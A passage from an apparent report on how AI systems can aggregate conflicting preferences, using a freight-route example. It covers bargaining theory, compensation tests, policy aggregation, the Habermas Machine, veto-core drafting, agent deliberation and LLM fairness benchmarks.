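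Like other tests that measure burdens in money, this one also favours placing them on poor people. At £10 per point, the full route is worth £1,760 more to the 80 than the small route. Compensating the 20 would take £520 if they are poor and accept £4 per point, but £2,600 if they are rich and want £20 per point. An AI that looks for the cheapest compensation will tend to send lorries past poor people's houses.

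The answer can also depend on the status quo. A resident might want £150 to accept the lorries but could raise only £50 to get rid of them. The full route is worth £2,400 to the 80, compared with no change. Opening it fails the test because the 20 would need £3,000 in compensation. If the lorries are already there, closing the road fails too, because the 20 can raise only £1,000 to compensate the 80.

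An AI that recommends a plan because compensation is possible should include the payment in the plan and specify the amount, who pays it and when. It should also check who receives the money, because payments to property owners may never reach their tenants. Payments that rise with the reported loss also give people a reason to exaggerate their losses.

### Losses that money can't repair

Money can pay for repairs to a cracked wall, but it can't give a child back a year of broken sleep, and if exhaust fumes cause a fatal asthma attack, the person who lost most isn't alive to receive it. The number 6.5 hides these differences because the scoring treats every loss as something that can be converted into points, and then into money.

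People may also resent the offer. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About half said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly payments, only about a quarter did. Some people may accept a burden as a civic duty but refuse to sell their consent, and others may take a generous offer as a sign of danger.

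Compensation in kind avoids some of these problems. Insulation reduces the noise itself, which may be why residents would prefer it to a cheque of the same value. When neither money nor insulation can repair a loss, an AI should report the harm separately rather than assign it a price in the bargain. If the loss violates a right, the option should already have been excluded.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

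*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the disagreement point as something a designer has to specify but usually leaves implicit. The next table shows how much depends on it when the parties can choose only among the four fixed options, with no payments.

| If talks fail | Each of the 80 gets | Each of the 20 gets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | Small route |
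| The full route stays open | 3 | −6 | Full route |
| The city picks one of the four options at random | 1.325 | −1.625 | Limited hours |

If payments are allowed, the lorries run all night whether the talks start from no change or from a road open to lorries, because the full route produces the most points in total. But the starting point changes how residents on the road fare. If 100 people bargain, each resident gains 1.2 points when the talks start from no change, but loses 6 and gets no payment when they start from an open road. Bargaining theory therefore lets existing power shape the result, and a group that has already imposed a harm can demand payment for stopping it.

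Threats can move the disagreement point too. Suppose the 80 persuade the city to announce that it will introduce limited hours if there is no deal. The disagreement point is then +1.5 for each of the 80 and −1 for each of the 20, a total of 100, so an agreement on the full route adds only 20 points, or 0.2 per person. Each of the 20 ends up at −0.8 instead of +1.2, even though the city never introduces limited hours. Nash analysed bargaining with threats in 1953.

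Impatience weakens a party in a similar way. In a well-known model, two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. If each round reduces the deal's value by 1 per cent for a haulage firm and 10 per cent for a tenant, the firm gets about nine-tenths of the surplus, whoever makes the first offer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also describes two people splitting a pie. One of them values each extra slice less than the last, and the Nash solution gives that person only a third. A poor person who badly needs the first few pounds may be in this position.

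Defenders of bargaining theory can reply that power affects whether an agreement lasts. A party will abandon an agreement that gives it less than it could get without one, and a fair plan helps nobody if it collapses. This is a good reason for a mediator between armed groups to take seriously what each side could get without a deal. It is a weaker reason for a city to do the same with its residents, because the city can bind them and has itself decided what happens if talks fail.

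Another reply is to start from a fair default instead of the actual one. The city could use what each resident is entitled to, such as nights within the legal noise limit, even if lorries already break it. It could also use the result of a procedure everyone accepts, such as a lottery, but then whoever lists the options affects the default. To guard against threats, the city can fix the default before talks begin and ignore anything a party does later to make the outcome without a deal worse for others.

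None of these defaults is neutral, since each implies a view about who owes what to whom. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), which concerns training a model on several objectives, instead calculates the disagreement point from a competition in which each objective is treated as a self-interested player. This is reasonable for training objectives, but among people it would reward whoever does best in a conflict. An AI that recommends a bargain should at least state which default it used and show the result under one or two others.

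### Policy aggregation

The same problems arise when one AI system acts repeatedly for several people who want different things. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) represent what each person wants as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation. The task is to combine these functions into one policy, which is a rule for what the system does in each situation.

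Adding up the rewards would again require a common scale, which the system can't learn from people's behavior. Alamdari and colleagues instead ask what share of all possible policies each person likes less than the chosen one. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. These descriptions together form a geometric shape, and the share is the fraction of its volume taken up by the policies the person likes less.

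A policy is q-quantile fair if every person likes it at least as much as a share q of all policies. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with q of at least 1/e, about 37 per cent, always exists. The average of all policies reaches this level, and in some cases no policy does much better. Because the average ignores people's preferences, the researchers search for the policy with the highest q. The measured shares still depend on how the designer describes the choices, because listing the same action twice enlarges the share of policies that use it.

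A simulation tested the idea with an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each care about a single warehouse. In another, ten people each care about a random set. The simulation also gave each person a random scale for penalties. In the table, a Gini index of 0 means that everyone gets the same, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of what people get. The Borda rule scores each policy by adding up, across people, the share of policies that each person likes less than that one.

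| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Lowest reward first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum rule got the largest total by almost ignoring one person. However, the test favours rules that disregard scale, because the scales were random and the scores put everyone's results on a range from 0 to 1. If a larger penalty had meant that a person really lost more, giving that person priority could have been right. Alamdari and colleagues also note that the method needs further work to handle more than thousands of people or situations, and that people might gain by misreporting what they want.

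### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also build a bargaining solution into a chatbot's training. An early example, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), sorts the people who compare answers into groups with similar preferences and trains a separate reward model for each group. At every step it finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

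In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 per cent of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues increased the ratio of majority to minority from 1:1 to 10:1. A single reward model's accuracy fell from 70 to 42 per cent for the minority and rose from 67 to 72 per cent for the majority.

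They then compared trained chatbots with the original model on 50 prompts. Judged by one minority's preferences, the max-min version won 60 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a version trained on data with a 10:1 ratio. The majority did no worse under max-min, with win rates of 57.5 and 55 per cent respectively. But GPT-4 both simulated the people and judged the answers, and a review can easily be both positive and short. The tests therefore provide little evidence about cases like the lorries, where one group's gain is another's loss.

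Looking only at the lowest score can also go wrong if the groups' scores aren't comparable. Han and colleagues show this with models that predict income from age in North Dakota. Age was about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as for predicting white workers' incomes. A method that minimises the largest shortfall any group has from its own best model captured 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but its predictions for white workers were worse than a simple average. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution captured 57 per cent of the possible improvement for each group. It also guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, if the baseline is one of the available models. The two groups had similar room for improvement in only 27 per cent of 400 combinations of states, groups and features.

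*APPA* (2026) adds the practical objection that training on the worst-off group alone discards what the other groups report and can stall once that group improves. Its method gives every group some weight, and gives more to groups with poor results so far. When the groups' results are nearly equal, it returns to a plain average.

### Nash welfare and conflicting preferences

Nash welfare lies between the sum rule and concern for the worst-off alone. *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) describes a family of averages that contains all three:

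Mₚ = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as the Nash product. As p goes to negative infinity, it approaches the smallest value.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare favours the answer that everyone likes moderately, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

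Much of this work multiplies people's utilities without subtracting a disagreement point, which implicitly sets that point at zero. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), for example, uses the product of users' expected scores to learn from their conflicting comparisons. In the freight case, if everyone starts at a well-being of 10, the geometric mean is 10.95 for limited hours, 10.74 for the small route and 10.27 for the full route. Limited hours therefore wins, whereas the Nash solution measured from no change selects the small route. Multiplying levels of well-being gives priority to the worse off, but it no longer guarantees that everyone gains.

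One comparison from each person can't support such a rule, because it doesn't distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these apart, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured.

Nash bargaining can also emerge without anyone choosing it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models that are retrained on whichever of their own outputs people select. If two groups of selectors want very different things, the model settles on a weighted Nash solution, in which the share of outputs that suit each group roughly matches that group's share of the selections. This works better for many separate decisions, such as a chatbot's answers, than for a single one, such as where a city builds a road.

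A language model can also simulate the bargaining. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for "virtual bargaining", in which the model lists everyone involved and the possible actions, then works out what rational negotiators would agree to. The model has to include people who aren't present, which could help the children on the freight road. But its answer depends on what it assumes each person would get if the talks failed, so officials should ask it to state that assumption.

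According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), people often settle for deals that leave possible gains for both sides unused, and models that learn from real negotiations will propose similar deals. The paper's method therefore steers the model towards the Nash solution while it is generating a proposal. Moving a finished proposal straight outwards until no joint gains remain doesn't solve the problem, because a proposal close to the disagreement point contains too little information about which direction to move in.

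## Using AI to draft proposals that fewer people reject

Groups use voting, veto and bargaining rules to choose among options already listed. An AI can also add options, and a good one can settle much of the argument. Suppose an AI reads the residents' letters and proposes opening the road all night to electric lorries only and insulating the homes along it. Electric lorries cost more to run, so each of the eighty gains 2.2 points instead of the 3 from the full route, while each of the twenty gains 0.2.

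The new plan totals 180 points, compared with 120 for the full route, and nobody loses. Among the original four options, the full route ranked first under the sum rule, while limited hours ranked first under the square-root priority formula and the complaint measure. The new plan ranks first under all three. But a majority vote still opens the road to every lorry, because the eighty prefer 3 points to 2.2. A city that uses an AI to draft proposals still needs a good rule for choosing among the drafts.

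### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the best-known drafting system, the Habermas Machine, on thousands of people in the United Kingdom. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. A group of about five people uses it to discuss a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other directly.

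1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts statements that might speak for the whole group. It writes 16 at a time, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*.
3. A second model looks at one person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. It does this for every member.
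4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process until it has four winning drafts.
5. The members rank these four drafts themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the group ranks those too.

Both elections use the Schulze method. A draft that beats every other draft in head-to-head votes wins. If the votes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, such as A over B and B over C. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. A draft wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Tessler and colleagues wanted a method in which near-identical drafts can't distort the result by splitting the vote, since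 a language model often writes the same thing several times in slightly different words.

### What the 2024 study found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers put 439 people into 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus each time their group preferred their statement. Members preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. But the human mediators weren't professionals, and this test had no round of critiques. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer, although people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

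The critiques helped. People preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. To check whether this was only because they had put work into it, the researchers ran another test in which some of the new drafts ignored the critiques. Groups ranked the drafts that used the critiques above those that ignored them.

Opinions within groups also moved closer together. On average, the majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In another 75 groups, members only read and rated each other's opinions, and their views moved no closer together. The AI may not have been essential, because opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's.

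To find out whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and each statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the mix of majority and minority opinion that would put each statement where it was. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement appealed more to the majority, so the minority had more to criticise.

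This is encouraging, but the weight is an average across many groups, and it measures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no. A statement about the freight road could lean by the right amount and still omit the four residents' worry about cracked walls. Outside raters who compared the AI's statements with the human mediators' found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view at all.

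People also tended to move towards the majority view, even as the statements moved towards the minority view. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't move further towards the majority, so the researchers doubt that simply seeing such statements caused the shift.

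The researchers repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation recruited to match the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so the statements it writes may repeat a group's false beliefs.

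### Why the designers switched from scores to rankings

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) described an earlier version of the system. They trained a model to predict how strongly each person would agree with a draft, then combined the predictions with a formula. Changing one setting moved the formula from the sum rule, through Nash welfare, to counting only the member predicted to agree least.

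Suppose three people would give draft A scores of 6, 6 and 3 out of 7, and draft B scores of 5, 5 and 4. Draft A has the higher average, but draft B is better for the most dissenting member. The choice depends on whether the third person's 3 means the same as anyone else's 3, which Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity". The third person also has a reason to exaggerate. If she writes so angrily that the model predicts she would give A a 1, A's total falls from 15 to 13, and B wins with 14.

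*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives these two problems as the drawbacks of scores. Rankings avoid both here. The system no longer relies on the doubtful assumption that one person's 3 can be compared with another's, and the third person gains nothing by sounding angrier, because she already ranks A last. But A now beats B by two votes to one, and the system can't be set to protect her by giving priority to the person who objects most.

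It isn't clear how much was lost in practice. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the settings in either the average or the lowest agreement in a group. Perhaps the best drafts did well on both measures, or perhaps the predictions were too rough to tell the drafts apart. The drafts did depend on what individuals had written, though. When the researchers withheld a few members' opinions from the model without telling anyone, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement.

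### An insult that wins the vote

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, argues that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it follows the majority. In its example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Suppose 51 out of 100 people slightly prefer the insult, the other 49 hate it, and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable. The Schulze method treats the 99 neutral statements much like a single option, so the insult wins by 51 to 49.

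They would instead choose from the proportional veto core, which excludes any option that a large enough group can block. In their version, the more often the model would write statements that a group prefers to an option, the smaller the group needs to be to block that option. Neutral statements make up 99 per cent of what the model writes, so a group that prefers them to the insult can block it with more than 1 per cent of the people. The 51 can't block the neutral statements, because they prefer only 1 per cent of the model's output to those statements.

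This protection works only if the model rarely writes insults. If it wrote them half the time, blocking them would take more than half the people, so the 49 could not do it. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that people must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable. For example, the model could answer each time from the point of view of a randomly chosen member of the public.

### Finding a draft by striking out the others

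Nobody can rank every statement that a model might write, so Chooi and colleagues propose an algorithm in which the AI draws a random sample of drafts. It then picks a random person to strike out the draft she likes least, and repeats this with another random person until one draft is left.

With the four original freight options, the result would depend largely on luck. Three people would each strike out one option. The full route survives only if all three live away from the road (51 per cent probability), limited hours survives if exactly one lives on it (38 per cent), and the small route survives otherwise. Luck matters less with a larger sample. If the AI drew 1,000 drafts, 250 for each plan, the twenty residents would make about 200 of the strikes and use them all on the full route. That isn't enough to eliminate its 250 versions, so one of them would almost always win, in line with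 the veto core for a group of twenty.

The algorithm's guarantee has a margin of error, ε. If ε is 0.05, a group with 30 per cent of the people can block a draft only if its members all prefer more than 75 per cent, rather than 70 per cent, of the model's output to that draft. Chooi and colleagues prove that the numbers of drafts and strikes needed grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the margin takes about four times as many of each. Neither number depends on the size of the population.

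They also prove that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better. Suppose half the people prefer one draft, half prefer another, and the model writes one of the two slightly more often. The draft that belongs in the veto core depends on which one the model writes more often, so identifying it is like detecting a slight bias in a coin.

For a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 10,800 drafts, and the first person to strike would have to find her least favourite among all of them. People could compare two drafts at a time instead, but the simplest version of that procedure would take about 58 million comparisons in total. A sample of 30 would very probably contain a suitable draft, but the city wouldn't know which one. The city would have to settle for a smaller sample or let a model predict people's choices, as the Habermas Machine does, in which case the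 guarantee would only be as reliable as the predictions.

Small samples did well in experiments with simulated people. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini simulated 100 Americans with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each of them and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Voting rules then chose a statement using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured how large a margin each winner needed to be in the veto core for all 100 people and statements, with zero being the best result.

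| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 |
| LLM writes a new statement from the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0095 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |

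Veto by consumption is Ianovski and Kondratev's rule, in which everyone removes tokens at the same speed. The researchers tested it instead of testing the random strikes directly. It was bound to do well, because the test measures what the rule is designed to achieve. The result for the Schulze method is more informative. Its average margin was never much more than 0.01, so the insulting statement is an example of what can go wrong, not a typical result. The gaps between the rules might be wider among real people, who disagree more than simulated ones.

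Asking a language model to write the compromise worked fairly well when the population was mixed but badly when it was one-sided. When all the simulated voters were conservatives and the topic was abortion, a model given only the 20 statements needed an average margin of 0.23, which was worse than choosing a statement at random. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered the margin to 0.11. The margin for veto by consumption stayed at about 0.001.

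### Bridging between opinion groups

Bridging methods look for statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. On Polis, an online consultation platform, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people with similar voting records into clusters and highlights statements with high approval in every cluster. One way to score a statement is to multiply its approval rates in the different clusters. If 95 per cent of the eighty residents and 10 per cent of the twenty approve of a statement, 78 per cent of all residents approve, but the product is only 0.095. A statement with 60 per cent approval in each cluster has a product of 0.36, so it ranks higher even though fewer residents approve of it.

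Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to notes that users write to correct or explain posts. The algorithm estimates each rater's general viewpoint from past ratings. It then discounts support from people who share a note's slant, and publishes the note only if enough support remains. Chooi and colleagues cite evidence that Community Notes reduces the spread of misinformation. Polis and Community Notes both work at a larger scale than the Habermas Machine has reached. Polis can also show officials a map of where people disagree, instead of producing a single statement.

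Bridging protects only the groups that the software has found. Suppose ten of the 100 residents work nights and sleep during the day. Eight live away from the road and two live on it. A proposal to move all deliveries to the daytime could win the approval of everyone else. Approval would be 90 per cent in both clusters, so the proposal would look like an ideal bridge, even though every night worker rejects it. The veto core covers all possible groups, but ten people in 100 could block the proposal only if they all liked it less than more than 90 per cent of the alternatives.

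### Whether agreement is the right goal

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several critics' arguments that these systems pursue the wrong goal. Volpe holds that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to argue on their own terms. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. If the twenty residents think the city always puts noisy things on their road, a well-worded compromise about lorries may make that complaint harder to raise.

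Tessler and colleagues answered part of this objection in their 2024 paper. People may endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, so it doesn't have to express a single view. For example, a hundred residents could all approve a statement that eighty of them want cheaper deliveries and twenty fear for their sleep. This is a good answer to the charge that the system hides conflict, but only if the system writes such statements. Because it selects the drafts that people approve of most, it will do so only when people prefer an honest account of their disagreement to a soothing one.

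Zaghouani would require every draft to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the conflicts that remain. Participants could see which contributions lay behind each clause and challenge any clause that misrepresented them. To check whether a resident's letter influenced a clause, the system would rewrite the clause without using the letter and compare the two versions. Zaghouani hasn't yet tested the proposal on a real consultation.

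*Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that showing people an AI's consensus statement may amount to "leading the witness". Someone who has no firm view about night lorries may take the statement as a sign of what reasonable neighbours think. One alternative is to let people write the proposals themselves. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that lets users write a policy and see how much support a model predicts for it among 90 people who gave recorded interviews. Users can then listen to those people's reasons and try again. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the reasons reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support, and their proposals acknowledged more viewpoints. The model's predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 per cent of the time, so the predicted support is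 only a rough guide.

### Agreement on words but not on policy

All 100 residents could endorse the statement "The city should protect people's sleep while keeping deliveries affordable". It fits every option in the freight table, including the two that the twenty reject. An AI searching for the most acceptable wording has a reason to write sentences like this, because each added detail gives somebody something to object to.

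*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem among AI agents that wrote policies on behalf of simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the participants always agreed at the first opportunity. When the researchers then asked the agents to divide a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another, disagreements appeared.

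*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which AI agents write and rank statements for their users. It also tests the trade-off between representativeness and practicality by comparing ten ways of producing a group statement across ten of the site's discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily officials could act on it. The site's own approach, which uses the Schulze method, produced the most representative statements, but the two judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 for practicality. Statements from a single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

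It is uncertain how much representation was lost by making the statements specific. One AI judge rated them as more representative of participants than an ordinary AI summary in 26 per cent of comparisons, while the other did so in 87 per cent. When two AI judges disagree this much, a city should ask the people concerned whether the statements represent them.

The simplest safeguard is to have residents judge specific plans instead of general principles. Each draft about the road should give the permitted hours, the number of lorries and who will pay for the insulation. If support collapses once these details are added, residents had mostly agreed on the wording. A general statement can still be useful early on, for instance to show that nobody wants to ban deliveries altogether, as long as officials don't present it as consent to a plan.

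### How well language models deliberate

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) also doubts that the Habermas Machine's high ratings show that people worked through their differences. The model may have just found a phrase that nobody minded. He would instead measure "meta-consensus", a shared understanding of how people's reasons lead to their choices. Two residents who disagree about the lorries can still have it if both see that one ranks the options differently because she cares more about sleep than prices.

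The Deliberative Reason Index puts a number on this. Members of a group rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how closely their ratings match, r(C), and how closely their rankings match, r(P), both as correlations. The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |r(C) − r(P)|

The score equals 1 if people share preferences to the same degree that they share reasons. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.2, the score for that pair is −0.2.

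Flechtner applied the index to groups of five AI agents discussing 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The study used 11 combinations of models in 1,980 runs, including 660 comparison runs without discussion. The agents argued about as politely and reasonably as people do, scoring 2.94 on a four-point scale compared with 2.98 for human participants. But with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by only about 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge. Discussion lowered their scores on Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala.

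The agents' opinions also started out about a third as far apart as people's. During discussion, people's views moved closer together, while the agents' moved slightly further apart. In a smaller test of 60 discussions, giving the agents personas based on real survey answers made their opinions more varied than people's, but the index still didn't improve.

We can infer little from these results about a system like the Habermas Machine, in which people supply the opinions and judge the drafts, because a model that debates poorly can still summarize other people's debate well. The results count more heavily against systems that replace the human participants with agents. The models also date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Flechtner concludes that the 2024 result is open to both readings and suggests using the index to decide between them.

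### Sending an agent in your place

Few residents have time to discuss every road, depot and bus timetable, but an agent that knows their views could do it for them. Such systems already exist. On Low and colleagues' website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins discussions on its own. When they wrote their report, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

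Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed users about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 with notes and 0.649 after interviews, where 1 means identical in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may already have had more unusual views, but the pattern fits Flechtner's finding that models fall back on similar positions.

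Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans each try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent to represent them in one, and gave an interview to a single AI that then decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. People rated the first two about equally fair, though one participant complained that her agent had been "steamrolled". However, the other four participants in every discussion were AI personas, so nobody had to face another person with a real stake in the outcome.

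A separate experiment with 5,947 discussions among agents showed how that can happen. Agents instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts pulled the final budget further towards their own side. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Exaggerated demands worked less well than honest figures but better than no figures.

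In the freight case, a haulage firm could pay for a stronger model and tell it to be stubborn and long-winded, while a tenant would probably use whatever the city provided. How hard an agent argued would then depend on its settings and not on how much its user stood to lose. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they haven't tested this. The city could also give everyone the same model and fix the length and order of the messages, but residents could still tell their agents not to compromise.

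*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If people stay away for this reason, the agents' discussion will miss their objections from the start.

Users who do take part may not notice when their agent gets their opinions wrong. Of the 91 people who had contributed through an agent hosted on Low and colleagues' site, only eight had ever corrected an opinion, despite weekly emails inviting them to check. A correction changed only what the agent did next, so mistaken opinions stayed in earlier discussions until the user found and fixed each one. For a decision that could disrupt someone's sleep, the city could require each resident to approve her agent's position before it counts. Residents would then spend some of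 the time the agent was meant to save, and the city would still need another way to hear from those who never reply.

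## Testing how language models weigh gains and losses

A city can tell an LLM which rule to use when weighing residents' gains and losses. If the city only asks which plan is best, how far one person's gain makes up for another's loss depends on the model's own tendencies. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested whether recent models leave the choice of rule to the people affected.

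In Du's test, two people rate five options, and the sum rule and the maximin rule, which favours the less satisfied person, pick different ones. Du gave 1,200 such cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When asked only for a recommendation, the models picked one option 93 to 98 per cent of the time. When the users said that the model shouldn't decide how to trade off their preferences, the models picked an option in only one of 3,600 answers. In nearly all the others, they explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose.

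When Du told the three models to favour either the highest total or the less satisfied person, all of them applied the rule perfectly. Without that instruction, how often they favoured each varied from model to model, and between invented ratings and real film ratings. A city that wants to choose the rule itself should therefore state it in the prompt.

### An allocation game with twenty models

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 LLMs hand out work. In each of 63 cases, a model assigned 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients of differing ability. If a recipient got a question wrong, the model could give it to someone else. Receiving a question counted as a benefit, like getting a job.

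The score multiplies equality by efficiency. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient got, so it equals 1 when everyone got the same number. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The table shows some of the models and three simple strategies. The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns, presumably because they are averages over many cases.

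| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

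Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian leaning, because they accepted severe inequality for the sake of output. Every model distributed tasks less equally than random choice did, but some of that inequality may come from poor judgement rather than a preference for efficiency. Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models, and two of the simple strategies outscored all of them. The most efficient model was only 57 per cent as efficient as the strategy that followed past returns. Shi and colleagues also found that models with high rankings as chatbots tended to rely more on the recipients' initial ratings than on their results.

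The game also provides little evidence about how models weigh objections, because it is more like a manager assigning work than a city deciding whether to disturb people's sleep. The recipients were smaller language models, which lose nothing when they get fewer tasks, and none of them complained. Efficiency measured what the group produced, not how much its members benefited, so high efficiency doesn't necessarily mean a large total under the sum rule.

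For a city, the most useful result from Shi and colleagues may be how easily the allocations changed. They added short passages to the prompts of ten models. Promising a reward for equal distributions, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points. Appeals to social norms or to the value of fairness raised equality by only 0.02 or 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4's equality rose the most, from 0.49 to 0.72 when the prompt threatened a penalty. Limiting the model's reasoning to one sentence had the opposite effect, and DeepSeek-V3's equality fell from 0.59 to 0.45. An office that asks for shorter answers to save money could therefore change its allocations without noticing.

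A model's choices also depend on the subject of the decision. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), eleven models chose among principles of medical ethics, and all favoured justice, most often as equal shares rather than shares according to need. DeepSeek-V3 had one of the strongest preferences for justice, yet a version of the same model produced less equal outcomes than random choice in the task game.

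### Dividing a national budget

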